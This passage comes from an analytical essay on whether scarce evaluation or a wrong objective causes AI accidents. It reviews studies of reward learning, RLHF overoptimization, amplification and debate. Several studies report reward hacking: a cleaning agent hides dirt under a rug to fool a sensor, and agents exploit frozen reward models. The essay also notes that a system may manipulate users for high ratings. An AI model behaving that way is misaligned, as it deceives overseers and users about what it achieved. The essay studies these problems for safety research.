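| TwoRooms | Guided | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| TwoRooms | Greedy search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
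| CliffWalk | Random | −1,157 | −1,275 | −1,236 | −956 | −426 |
| CliffWalk | Guided | −1,249 | −370 | −133 | −99 | −73 |
| CliffWalk | Greedy search | −96 | −84 | −75 | −66 | −13 |

In Graph, where the agent moves along two rows of eight nodes and earns a reward for every move, the results closely match the separate-source prediction. Returns rise with the budget under every rule until they reach the maximum of 8. The results are similar in Breakout, a larger environment, and neither improvement required redesigning the objective. With guided selection, the Breakout agent scored 7.1 when 15% of states had true rewards, 14.1 at 30% and 17.4 at 45%, compared with 17.8 when all states did.

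TwoRooms shows what a shortage of evaluations does when it leaves the objective almost intact. The agent starts in one room and has to pass through a narrow opening to a goal in the other. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so recording a missing reward as zero is correct almost everywhere. The results under random selection are close to

1 − (1 − p)²

where p is the share of states with true rewards. This formula gives 0.19, 0.51, 0.75, 0.91 and 0.99 for the five budgets. It is the chance that a random selection includes at least one of two important states, which would make sense if the agent could enter the goal from two neighbouring squares. An agent that has seen one of those rewards can find its way to the goal, and an agent that has seen neither knows nothing about what it should do. The failures come from missing information, like the loss of the concert ticket, and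 a luckier selection of the same size would have prevented them. Guided selection does worse than random selection here because it favours common states, while the opening and the states beyond it are rare in the records.

CliffWalk gives the specification view more support. The agent must cross a grid beside a cliff, and it loses 1 point for each step and 100 for each fall. Since all the rewards are penalties, a step over the cliff from a state without a true reward appears to carry no penalty. Under random selection, raising the budget from 10% to 50% of states brought no improvement, although every added reward was true. The agent was optimizing a mixture of true penalties and false zeros, which still favoured disastrous behaviour.

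Chaudhari and colleagues agree that recording zeros makes these effects stronger, and also tested a rule that leaves missing rewards undefined. With guided selection and a budget of 10%, the new rule improved the return in CliffWalk from −1,249 to −414. This comparison does not isolate the harm from the zeros, because the new rule also tells the agent to copy the recorded behaviour where rewards are missing, and an expert had chosen about half of the recorded actions. At a budget of 90%, the new rule did worse, with a return of −147 compared with −73. Still, the CliffWalk results show that the treatment of missing evaluations can matter as much as the number of true ones, unless the budget is large enough to leave few gaps.

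The greedy results show how few rewards an agent needs if someone knows which ones to reveal. In CliffWalk, revealing rewards for a well-chosen 10% of the states worked better than revealing them for 90% chosen at random, because the selection included states beside the cliff. But the search found those states by using an evaluator that gave the true return of every policy the search tried. Choosing two of Graph's 16 states takes 16 + 15 = 31 calls to the evaluator, and each call scores a whole policy. Designers who could run that many evaluations would have less need to ration them.

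More evaluations also fail to help when the records lack what the agent needs to learn. Chaudhari and colleagues varied who had generated the records in Breakout and then revealed every reward. The agent scored 17.8 when an expert had chosen 30% of the recorded actions and the rest were random, but only 0.8 when all were random and 5.6 when the expert had chosen them all. The purely random records contained the most distinct states, so variety alone was not enough. With the 30% expert mixture, the agent scored 16.3 even when it had true rewards for only 15% of the states. Unlimited evaluation therefore cannot make up for bad data, which fits the 2016 paper's listing of faulty learning as a separate source of accidents.

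### Training on the cheap signal alone

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tests the opposite extreme, in which the agent has unlimited access to the easily obtained signal but never receives the true reward. A simulated cleaning robot works in a grid of 25 squares with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, up to 24. The true reward counts the pieces of dirt that reach the bin.

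Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt had an average sensor score of 24.0 and a true score of 0, while the honest policy scored 23.9 and 3.6. Osei then trained a neural network for 500 episodes of 40 steps each, rewarding it for improvements in the sensor reading, with small bonuses for approaching dirt, or for approaching the bin when carrying some. The true score stayed near zero throughout training, and the final policy had a sensor score of 23 and a true score of 0.

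This is what the specification view predicts for pure substitution. Osei's remedy was also a change of specification: a penalty for covering dirt, and another for still carrying a piece when the episode ended. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has reached the bin, lies under a rug, or is still in the robot's possession, so

sensor gain = dirt in the bin + penalized events

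Subtracting the penalized events from the sensor gain with a weight of 1 would give exactly the true reward. Osei used a weight of 2, which also makes cheating worse than doing nothing. The agent never received the true reward directly, but the designer supplied an equivalent correction by listing every way to cheat, which is possible in a grid with six actions. Christiano's argument for a costly objective starts from the fact that designers usually cannot make such a list.

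The corrected agent stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces, while its sensor score was still 23. The penalty was not enough by itself. Osei had also added 20 demonstrations of correct cleaning, because covering dirt takes one action, while delivering it takes a long sequence that the agent rarely finds by chance. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its true score fell back towards that of the uncorrected agent even though the penalty remained. The agent needed both corrections because its objective was wrong and it had too little experience of the right behaviour.

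The experiment is small and uses one fixed layout for training. Osei also seems to misreport the first agent's sensor gain as 2, since a rise from 20 clean squares at the start to 23 at the end is a gain of 3. This does not affect the true score of zero. More important for the present question, no agent trained on a few true rewards. Revealing the number of pieces in the bin after, say, one episode in a hundred would have shown whether scarce evaluations could replace Osei's list.

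### Limited evaluations with and without a proxy

A protein-design experiment comes closer to a direct comparison. In *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution*, Nie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to improve proteins by changing the amino acids they are made of. Biologists do this in the laboratory by producing many variants, testing them, and starting again from the best. Each test takes time and money, so the number of tests is the evaluation budget.

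In GFP-hard, one of Nie and colleagues' harder tasks, the agent starts with dim variants of a green fluorescent protein 237 amino acids long and has to find brighter ones. On a scale where 1 is the brightest variant in the original data, the best 128 starting variants average about 0.09. In each of 15 rounds, the oracle, their name for the function that stands in for the true objective, scores 128 new variants, for a total of 1,920 evaluations.

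In the standard design, a neural network proxy for the oracle provides all the training rewards. At the end of each round, the proxy picks the 128 most promising new variants, the oracle scores them, and the proxy trains on the results. This is the fitted-model design with fresh evaluations in every round. Nie and colleagues compared this design with two agents that received rewards directly from the oracle.

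| Reward during training | Limit on oracle evaluations | Mean score of the top 128 variants | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Proxy, updated each round | 128 per round | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Oracle | 128 per round | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The difference of 0.66 between the two oracle agents is the best evidence here for the separate-source view. Both agents had the same objective and received only true scores, so the low result cannot come from a misspecified reward. Nie and colleagues attribute it to the small number of attempts the agent could learn from. Allowing more evaluations closed the gap, as expected under this view, but the experiment compares only two budgets and does not show how many evaluations would have been enough.

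The proxy raised the mean score from 0.41 to 1.00 with the same number of oracle evaluations, recovering about 90% of that gap. It gave the agent a reward whenever the agent needed one, but it also brought outside knowledge, because it started from a network that other researchers had already trained. The experiment does not show how much of the 0.59 improvement came from each advantage.

The remaining difference of 0.07 comes from training on an updated proxy instead of the oracle itself. It is small compared with the failure of Osei's first agent, whose proxy never changed and did not distinguish removing dirt from hiding it. A specification critic could fairly say that the protein agent was still optimizing the wrong objective, but the error in that objective shrank as evaluations came in and did little harm to the final result.

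The harm would probably have been greater if the agent had optimized the proxy more thoroughly. Nie and colleagues tested this on GB1, a smaller task in which only four positions in a protein can change. With 20 possible amino acids at each position, the proxy could rank all 160,000 variants. The variants that the final proxy ranked highest had a mean true score of 0.45, compared with 0.59 for those found by the reinforcement-learning agent. On GFP-hard, two simpler methods that repeatedly chose the changes the final proxy scored highest averaged 0.91 and 0.92, compared with the agent's 1.00. Nie and colleagues conclude that the proxy overestimates some variants and that their agent's more limited search partly avoids them.

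Their training procedure partly enforces this restraint by ending an attempt as soon as the agent finds a variant that the proxy prefers to the starting one, or after three changes. The agent therefore stays close to variants that the oracle has already scored, and larger changes accumulate only over several rounds, with new evaluations in between. These results support the specification view's claim that perfectly optimizing the proxy would not produce the best variants. They also show that designers can get good results from an imperfect proxy by limiting how far the agent goes between evaluations.

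### What the oracle measures

The GFP oracle is a trained model too. Nie and colleagues took it from earlier research, along with the starting version of the proxy, and no laboratory produced or tested the variants in this comparison. The agent with unlimited access had a mean score of 1.07, which is higher than the score of any variant in the original data. Those proteins might really glow more brightly, or the agent might have found sequences that the oracle scores too highly. For a biologist who wants a brighter protein, the oracle is itself a proxy for measured brightness, and the agent with unlimited access optimized it harder than the other agents did.

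The comparison still measures what happens when evaluations of a fixed objective are scarce, because the oracle's score defines success. It is less clear how much the comparison shows about real proteins, because the oracle and the first version of the proxy came from the same research and may share errors. If they do, the difference between their results would understate how much worse results get when a proxy replaces laboratory tests. The agent's choices have some outside support, since it found a combination of three changes that earlier laboratory work had validated. In the simulation, variants with all three averaged 0.91, compared with 0.23 for those with two and 0.07 for those with one.

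GB1 has a firmer basis because its scores come from laboratory measurements of 149,361 of the 160,000 variants. In Osei's grid and the games, the correct objective exists because the programmers wrote it. A computer can count the pieces of dirt in a simulated bin at every step with very little computation, so true evaluations are scarce only because the experimenters withhold them. These experiments can therefore show how a learner copes with too few true evaluations, but they assume that true evaluations can be obtained.

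## Reward models trained on few evaluations

The protein agent trained on a network's predictions of tests that were too expensive to run for every variant. Developers do the same when the objective depends on human judgement. They train a *reward model* to predict people's judgements from a small sample, then train the system on those predictions. Supporters of the separate-source view can point out that the judgements may all be correct, while supporters of the specification view can point out that the system trains only on estimates of them.

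### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano and colleagues developed their version of the method in 2017 for Atari games and simulated robots. Developers have since used it widely to train language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the predicted reward.
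2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons so far.

As the policy improves, the agent starts to do things that aren't in any of the clips people have judged, so people have to keep judging new clips.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. To turn choices into rewards, they assumed that

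P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

where S₁ and S₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips. If S₁ is higher by 1, the person should prefer clip 1 about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training looks for the predicted rewards that best explain the choices people made.

In the Atari experiments, people made 5,500 comparisons per game. Each comparison covered two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 (0.55%) of the 50 million steps in a run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took five hours of work and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for a run cost about $25. Human judgement no longer dominated the cost, and Christiano had argued that its expense would stop mattering at that point.

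*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* also tested how much an agent loses by seeing so few evaluations, by replacing the person with a program that knew the true reward and always preferred the clip with more of it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents with 700 of these synthetic labels nearly matched agents that received the true reward at every step. With 1,400 labels they did slightly better, perhaps because the reward model guided them earlier by giving credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. On Atari games, agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider with 3,300 labels, but never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. These results mostly fit the separate-source view, since every comparison was correct and more comparisons generally helped.

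### One failure under three headings

The timing of the labels also mattered. In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the beginning of training and never updated the reward model afterwards. In Pong, where a player scores by hitting a ball past the opponent, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

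All three sources in the 2016 paper could explain this failure. Under costly evaluation, people judged too little of the agent's play, and comparing late rallies with winning shots would have corrected the reward model. Under a wrong objective, the reward model scored endless rallies too highly, so even an agent that optimized it perfectly would have played them. Under faulty learning, the reward model was trained on a beginner's play and then used to score a much better player, a case of distributional shift. Christiano and colleagues offer the last explanation, but they also describe the agent as maximizing a reward that captured only part of the true one.

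The standard agent had about as many labels, spread over the whole run, and did nearly as well on Pong as ordinary reinforcement learning. The total number of labels therefore cannot fully explain the problem, which the designers fixed without writing a new objective. But the timing of the labels mattered only because there were so few. If people could have judged everything the agent did, the reward model would not have had to generalize to unfamiliar play.

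*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) treats the amount of feedback, the distribution of feedback and reward hacking as separate challenges, but proposes collecting feedback during training as a remedy for all three. It states that a sufficiently flexible model can learn the correct reward function from infinite data "from the right distribution". In the extreme case, the model could store the right answer for every situation. The 2016 criterion for a wrong objective mentions infinite data but not the condition about distribution, which infinitely many labels on a beginner's rallies would not have met.

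*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) shows why a reward model needs continued correction. The experimenters froze the fully trained reward model from their best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent's predicted reward rose while its actual game score fell sharply. Good performance by the agent trained alongside a reward model therefore does not show that the reward model is a safe objective for another agent.

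Leike and colleagues use the term *reward-result gap* for the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent's behaviour appears to optimize. This gap belongs under faulty learning, and more labels would not close it, because an agent with a correct reward model may still explore too little or stop improving too early. For example, a cleaning robot that never opens a cupboard won't learn that cleaning inside it would earn a high reward.

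Leike and colleagues suggest several ways to make better use of a small number of evaluations. An agent that already understands concepts such as fairness and cooperation might need far fewer labels to learn what its user wants. Designers could also train agents to search for behaviour that fools the reward model, and have people judge that behaviour, but Leike and colleagues warn that this might require more labels than people can provide. The two views overlap here, because repairing a misspecified reward model requires true evaluations.

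Leike and colleagues also propose reducing the effort each judgement takes. A person scoring a novel would have to read all of it, but AI assistants could summarize the plot and check the grammar. Each assistant would learn its simpler task from a reward model. Leike and colleagues call this recursive reward modeling, and leave open whether the assistants' errors would accumulate.

### How the true reward rises and falls

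In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far they could optimize a language model against a reward model before the true reward started to fall. Measuring this with people would have taken too many labels, so they replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called it the gold model and defined its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the language model's answers. They used up to 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimized the language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

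They measured the amount of optimization by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of log(p_new/p_start) over the new policy's answers, where p_new and p_start are the probabilities of an answer under the new and starting policies. Gao and colleagues use its square root, d = √KL, as the distance. For reinforcement learning, the gold score R, measured as a gain over the starting policy, follows

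R(d) = d(α − β log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, it follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, α gives the gain from optimization and β gives the loss that eventually exceeds it. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = exp(α/β). The following values are illustrative and assume α = 1.

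| β | Distance at the peak | True reward at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.33 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 | 55 |

Halving β from 0.50 to 0.25 lets the policy move more than seven times as far before further training does harm.

The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

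The curves are averages, and results for single questions are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to one small proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model only stands in for human judgement, and here it rated the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer.

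Training reward models on more comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues checked whether these models had trained for too short a time. Going through the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. This is good evidence that a shortage of evaluations can limit the result by itself, because extra training on the same comparisons did not make up for it.

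With the labels fixed at 90,000, β also fell smoothly as the reward model's parameter count rose, while α for reinforcement learning barely changed. Some of the harm must therefore have come from the limits of the small reward models, which would count as faulty learning in the 2016 paper's classification. Policy size made little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

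### More labels or more optimization

Suppose that β falls towards zero as labels accumulate. If designers fix the number of labels and let the policy move ever further, the true reward eventually drops below its starting level, however small β is, which supports the specification view. If they instead fix the distance d and keep adding labels, the loss disappears and the true reward approaches αd, which supports the separate-source view.

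Gao and colleagues found that α and β change less regularly with the number of labels than with the size of the reward model, and they did not show that β reaches zero. A real project has a limited number of labels and stops training at some point, so it reaches neither limit. Its designers need to know whether they have enough labels for the distance they want the policy to move.

Not every error in a reward model makes the true reward fall. Suppose the predicted reward equals the true reward plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing outputs with a high predicted reward selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The share of the apparent gain that is real is

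Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, only 80% of the predicted gain is real, but stronger selection still increases the true reward. Gao and colleagues associate this kind of error with α and attribute β mostly to outputs unlike the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better among the examples people judged, the reward model might keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

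The problem persists when designers leave out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. When GPT-4's preferences were used in place of the true reward, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### Collecting new judgements

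Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of repeated labelling. Suppose designers divide the total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

When α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 7.4, a single reward model leaves the policy no better than at the start, while four rounds raise the true reward by about 5.1. Each doubling of the number of rounds raises the true reward equally, so each further round adds less than the one before. The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because it breaks down at very short distances.

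Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated labelling over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model labelled them in place of human judges. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and the policy had 410 million. Wolf and colleagues varied how each new reward model used earlier labels and where each new policy started.

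In the first round, the gold score followed the familiar pattern and fell below zero once KL passed about 200. In later rounds the reward models matched the gold model more closely, and by the fourth round the gold score stayed positive even at large KL when the policy restarted from its original state each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. This fits a formula with diminishing returns but does not test it directly, because a policy that restarts each round does not accumulate KL across rounds.

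Two of the ways of using labels help to separate the effect of fresh labels from the effect of more labels. In one, each reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons. The results still improved greatly over the first round, although each reward model trained on no more labels than the first, so the gain must have come from judging the answers of a more optimized policy. In the other, each reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, up to 4,000 in the fourth round. This did better still, so the number of labels also mattered.

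New labels did not always undo the damage from earlier rounds. When each round continued from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, the average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied after long optimization. If a policy rarely produces good answers, a better reward model has few to reward. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method they tried.

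Designers might do better by choosing which behaviour to judge. Dann and colleagues prove that finding the policy that most exploits a learned simulator is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the reward is an estimate of the simulator's error at each step. Designers can train an agent to look for these errors, collect real data where it finds them, and refit the simulator. Dann and colleagues prove that this process converges under their assumptions. Designers could search for flaws in a reward model in a similar way.

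### When an error in the reward helps

According to a strong version of the specification view, any difference between the reward and the true objective makes the objective wrong. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some differences make the true reward rise faster. They study policy-gradient training, in which each possible output y has an internal score called a logit, and a higher logit makes the output more probable. In their simplest case, the logit changes at the rate

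π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the current probability of the output, r(y) is its reward, and V is the policy's average reward. A probable output with a fairly good reward can therefore gain ground much faster than an excellent but rare one.

Suppose a language model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a bad one 69% of the time. The true rewards for these answers are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average reward is −0.44. The table compares training on the true reward with training on a false reward that scores the mediocre answer as −1.

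| Reward in training | Logit change, excellent answer | Logit change, mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 | 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 |
| Mediocre answer scored as −1 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 | 0.30 × (−0.02) = −0.006 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit at first grows about 26 times as fast as the excellent answer's. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, so the excellent answer hardly ever appears and learning slows. The false reward moves the policy towards the excellent answer from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof covers a single prompt, exact updates and outputs that do not influence each other's logits.

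They call an error of this kind beneficial. An error is usually benign, or has little effect, if the output's incorrect reward is below the policy's initial average reward or if the starting policy almost never produces the output. For the second condition, their guarantee requires the output's initial probability to be smaller than a bound that shrinks exponentially with training time, so a rare trick that is harmless in a short run may not stay harmless in a long one. Harmful errors include giving a bad output a higher reward than the best one, which can lead to reward hacking, and giving a bad output a mediocre reward, which can hinder the policy's improvement.

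Counting errors is a poor way to judge a reward model. The usual measure, ranking accuracy, is the share of cases in which the reward model scores the preferred output above the alternatives. Shang and colleagues changed it to ignore a wrong ranking when every rejected output still scored below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the new measure was usually better at predicting which reward models would bring the largest gains. But its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

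In another experiment, a language model was trained to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In other cases, half points worked and the stricter reward failed, so the best reward depends on what the model can already do.

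These results rule out only the strong version of the specification view. In the example with three answers, the false reward still ranks the excellent answer first, so a perfect learner would learn to give that answer under either reward. The false reward therefore passes the perfect-learning test, which depends only on the best policy, not on the speed of learning. A supporter of the specification view can accept this and object only to proxies that make harmful behaviour the best policy, as a reward for using bleach does.

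The results also complicate the view that costly evaluation is a separate source of accidents, because a policy trained on the true reward at every step can still get stuck on mediocre answers. More evaluations would not help it, since it already has all of them. Designers with few labels also cannot count on the reward model's errors being beneficial. They would have to know which outputs are mediocre and whether the policy can reach better ones to introduce a beneficial error deliberately. If the policy cannot do better, a low reward for mediocre outputs steers it away from the best it can produce.

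## When no procedure gives the right answer at any price

Researchers who test reward models can decide in advance whose judgments count as correct, but designers outside the laboratory have to find their own judge. The view that costly evaluation is a separate source of accidents depends on Amodei and colleagues' assumption that some judge can give the right answer. If every available judge is wrong, spending more only produces more wrong answers, and it is no longer clear in what sense the objective is correct but expensive to evaluate.

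"Too expensive" describes some obstacles to evaluation better than others. An evaluation may be slow but available, or its result may arrive only years later. The judge may be unable to understand the work no matter how long they study it, or the designers may disagree about what they want.

### Slow answers and late answers

If a user needs three hours to inspect an office, "too expensive" accurately describes the problem, because the inspection works and twice the money buys twice as many inspections.

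Money helps less when the right answer takes years to arrive. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of an AI system that compares two designs for a city's public transport. The AI could imitate human judgements, but these may be far from the best possible. It could instead learn from how transport systems turn out in the long run, but each new result takes ten years. A rich designer could build a hundred transport systems at once and would still wait ten years for the first result. Four successive rounds of labelling, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, would take forty years, and Christiano's measure of cost has no term for this delay.

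"Too expensive" still fits if time counts as a cost. The right answer will eventually exist, and getting it doesn't require changing the objective. But designers are unlikely to wait. Christiano and colleagues observe that when an accurate signal is out of reach, people often settle for a short-term proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction in place of long-term benefit to society. An agent that maximizes reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. If the first correction comes after ten years, the system optimizes the wrong objective for that whole time, as the specification view holds.

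### Work that the judge cannot understand

People can do some tasks, such as labelling an image, and can judge others that they can't do, such as a simulated robot's backflip. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that people can neither do nor judge, because the work is too hard to follow or its flaws are too subtle. One of its examples is a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied.

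Suppose a flawed proof convinces 90% of such judges. Asking 10,000 of them instead of ten gives a more precise estimate of the proof's quality, but the estimate settles at 0.9 when the true score is 0. This error is a bias, so neither more episodes nor more evaluations will remove it.

Whether this is a specification problem depends on what the designers take their objective to be. If the objective is the judge's approval, it fails the perfect-learning test, because a perfect learner with infinitely many verdicts would produce whatever convinces the judge most reliably, including flawed proofs if they are more convincing than sound ones. If the objective is a valid proof, the designers have specified it correctly, and logicians can state it as formal rules, but no available judge can apply it. The specification view is therefore right about what the system trains on, but it doesn't follow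 that the designers failed to define what they want. A transport plan poses a further problem, because no formal rules define a good one.

Evaluation can be called "too expensive" only if someone else could do it, such as an expert, a large team or a person with capable assistants, or if the judge could understand the work but lacks information that the system has. For example, a robot's records may show that it swept dirt under a rug, while the inspector sees only a clean floor. The information exists, so better tools or more effort might obtain it. Alignment researchers call the task of giving an overseer enough of the system's information to judge it *informed oversight*.

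### Designers who want different things

Suppose two partners share an office. One wants old papers thrown out and the other wants to keep them all. The first partner scores a robot 1 if it throws the papers out and 0 if it leaves them alone, and the second does the reverse. If each partner does half of the inspections, both robots average 0.5. If the first partner does 60% of them, throwing the papers out averages 0.6 and leaving them alone averages 0.4, so the split of inspections determines the objective. More inspections would only make these averages more precise.

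The partners have to decide how much weight each of them gets. That is a choice of objective, so the claim that this is a specification problem holds better here than for the judge who cannot follow a proof. The perfect-learning test is also hard to apply, because the partners disagree about what counts as harm. Any objective they choose may be misspecified by one partner's standards and correct by the other's.

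Some disagreements are about facts. If both partners want to keep whatever the tax office might ask for and disagree only about the rules, an accountant can settle the matter for a fee. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested a similar case, in which people with opposing beliefs judged factual claims about COVID-19 after two AI systems had argued over them. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. Evidence can resolve disputes like these, so it can make sense to call them too expensive to settle.

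Real tasks often mix facts and values. To compare two transport systems, someone must forecast how many people will use each and decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh costs now against costs later. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining the answers requires value judgements, and hope an AI system can learn these while it learns the task.

### An ideal evaluation that nobody carries out

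For work that no judge understands, researchers have tried to preserve the premise that some procedure gives the right answer by defining an evaluation that would do so if anyone could carry it out. Since no one can, the practical problem is to approximate that evaluation.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan that requires such a definition. Its author works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) but speaks only for himself. ARC hopes to estimate how often an AI model would behave catastrophically by analysing the model's internal structure, without waiting for such behaviour to appear in tests. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. The plan needs, among other things, a mathematically well-defined function that scores the model's outputs or states of the world, "even a slow and impractical one". Speed presumably matters little because the estimates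 would not come from running the function on many samples.

The requirement calls for a definition but sets no limit on cost, so it separates cost from specification more sharply than the 2016 paper does. Nobody has that definition yet. The author considers the question of what to align to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, and notes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well. The best current plans are to defer to the user's future self, or to the model's guess about what an idealized future self would want. Under either plan, designers must distinguish a system that makes the world better from one that makes the user think the world is better. The author regards this as a technical problem that calls for decoupled feedback. Deferring to a future self also leaves open whose future self should decide when designers disagree.

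### Amplification

Christiano and colleagues propose a different ideal: an enormous team of copies of one human expert, who divide a question among themselves until every part is easy. Their method, iterated amplification, trains an AI system to approximate the team's answers. It repeats four steps:

1. The expert takes a question and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. The current version of the AI system answers the smaller questions.
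3. The expert combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The system trains to give the combined answer directly.

At first the system's answers are useless, so the expert can answer only questions that need no help. The system learns to copy those answers. The expert can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, and the system learns to copy those answers too.

One test task shows how much work this avoids. The system gets a table that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to find where an item ends up after, say, 32 moves. The expert splits this into two questions about 16 moves each. If the splitting continued, those would become four questions about 8 moves, then eight about 4, and so on down to 32 single lookups. The ideal team would double in size with each level and do all of this work for every question. In training, the expert splits the question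 only once, because the system has already learned to answer questions about 16 moves.

The method also saves most of the expert's time, because a second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers. Across five such tasks, training consulted the expert 6,000 to 24,000 times, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification learned almost as quickly as supervised learning but used about twice as much computation per question. However, the expert was a hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

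The trained system can fall short of the team because small errors accumulate. Suppose each lookup and each combination has an independent 1% chance of going wrong. The question about 32 moves involves 32 lookups and 31 combinations, so the final answer has a 0.99⁶³, or about 53%, chance of being right. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 94%. These mistakes count as faulty learning if the team's own answer would have been right.

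Establishing whether the team would have been right is much harder. A designer can correct an easily obtained signal with a few full evaluations, but nobody can carry out even one evaluation by the ideal team, so there is nothing to compare the signal with. The researchers could check the system against known answers in the five test tasks, but they designed amplification for tasks without known answers. Amplification relies instead on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of the system does better than one copy alone.

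The amplification paper's wording leans towards the specification view. Its abstract opens with tasks that have "complex or hard-to-specify objectives" and a warning against using an "easier-to-specify proxy", whereas in 2016 Christiano, Amodei and their co-authors had written of "cheaper approximations". The 2018 debate paper, which Christiano and Amodei also co-wrote, similarly presents human judgement as a way of specifying complex goals. But the wording of an abstract is not a classification of the problem, and both abstracts also mention tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. The body of the amplification paper gives a better reason for the new language. Christiano and colleagues write that where no external measure of quality exists, the way the expert breaks up a question can serve "to define the task". The expert's choices then determine what counts as a good answer,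 as well as making evaluation feasible.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues want a human judge to benefit from a vast argument while hearing only a small part of it. Two copies of an AI system each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. An ideal evaluation would examine the whole tree of possible arguments, with every reply to every point, but the judge sees only one path through it. If both sides play well, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree, because each side chose the most damaging replies it could find.

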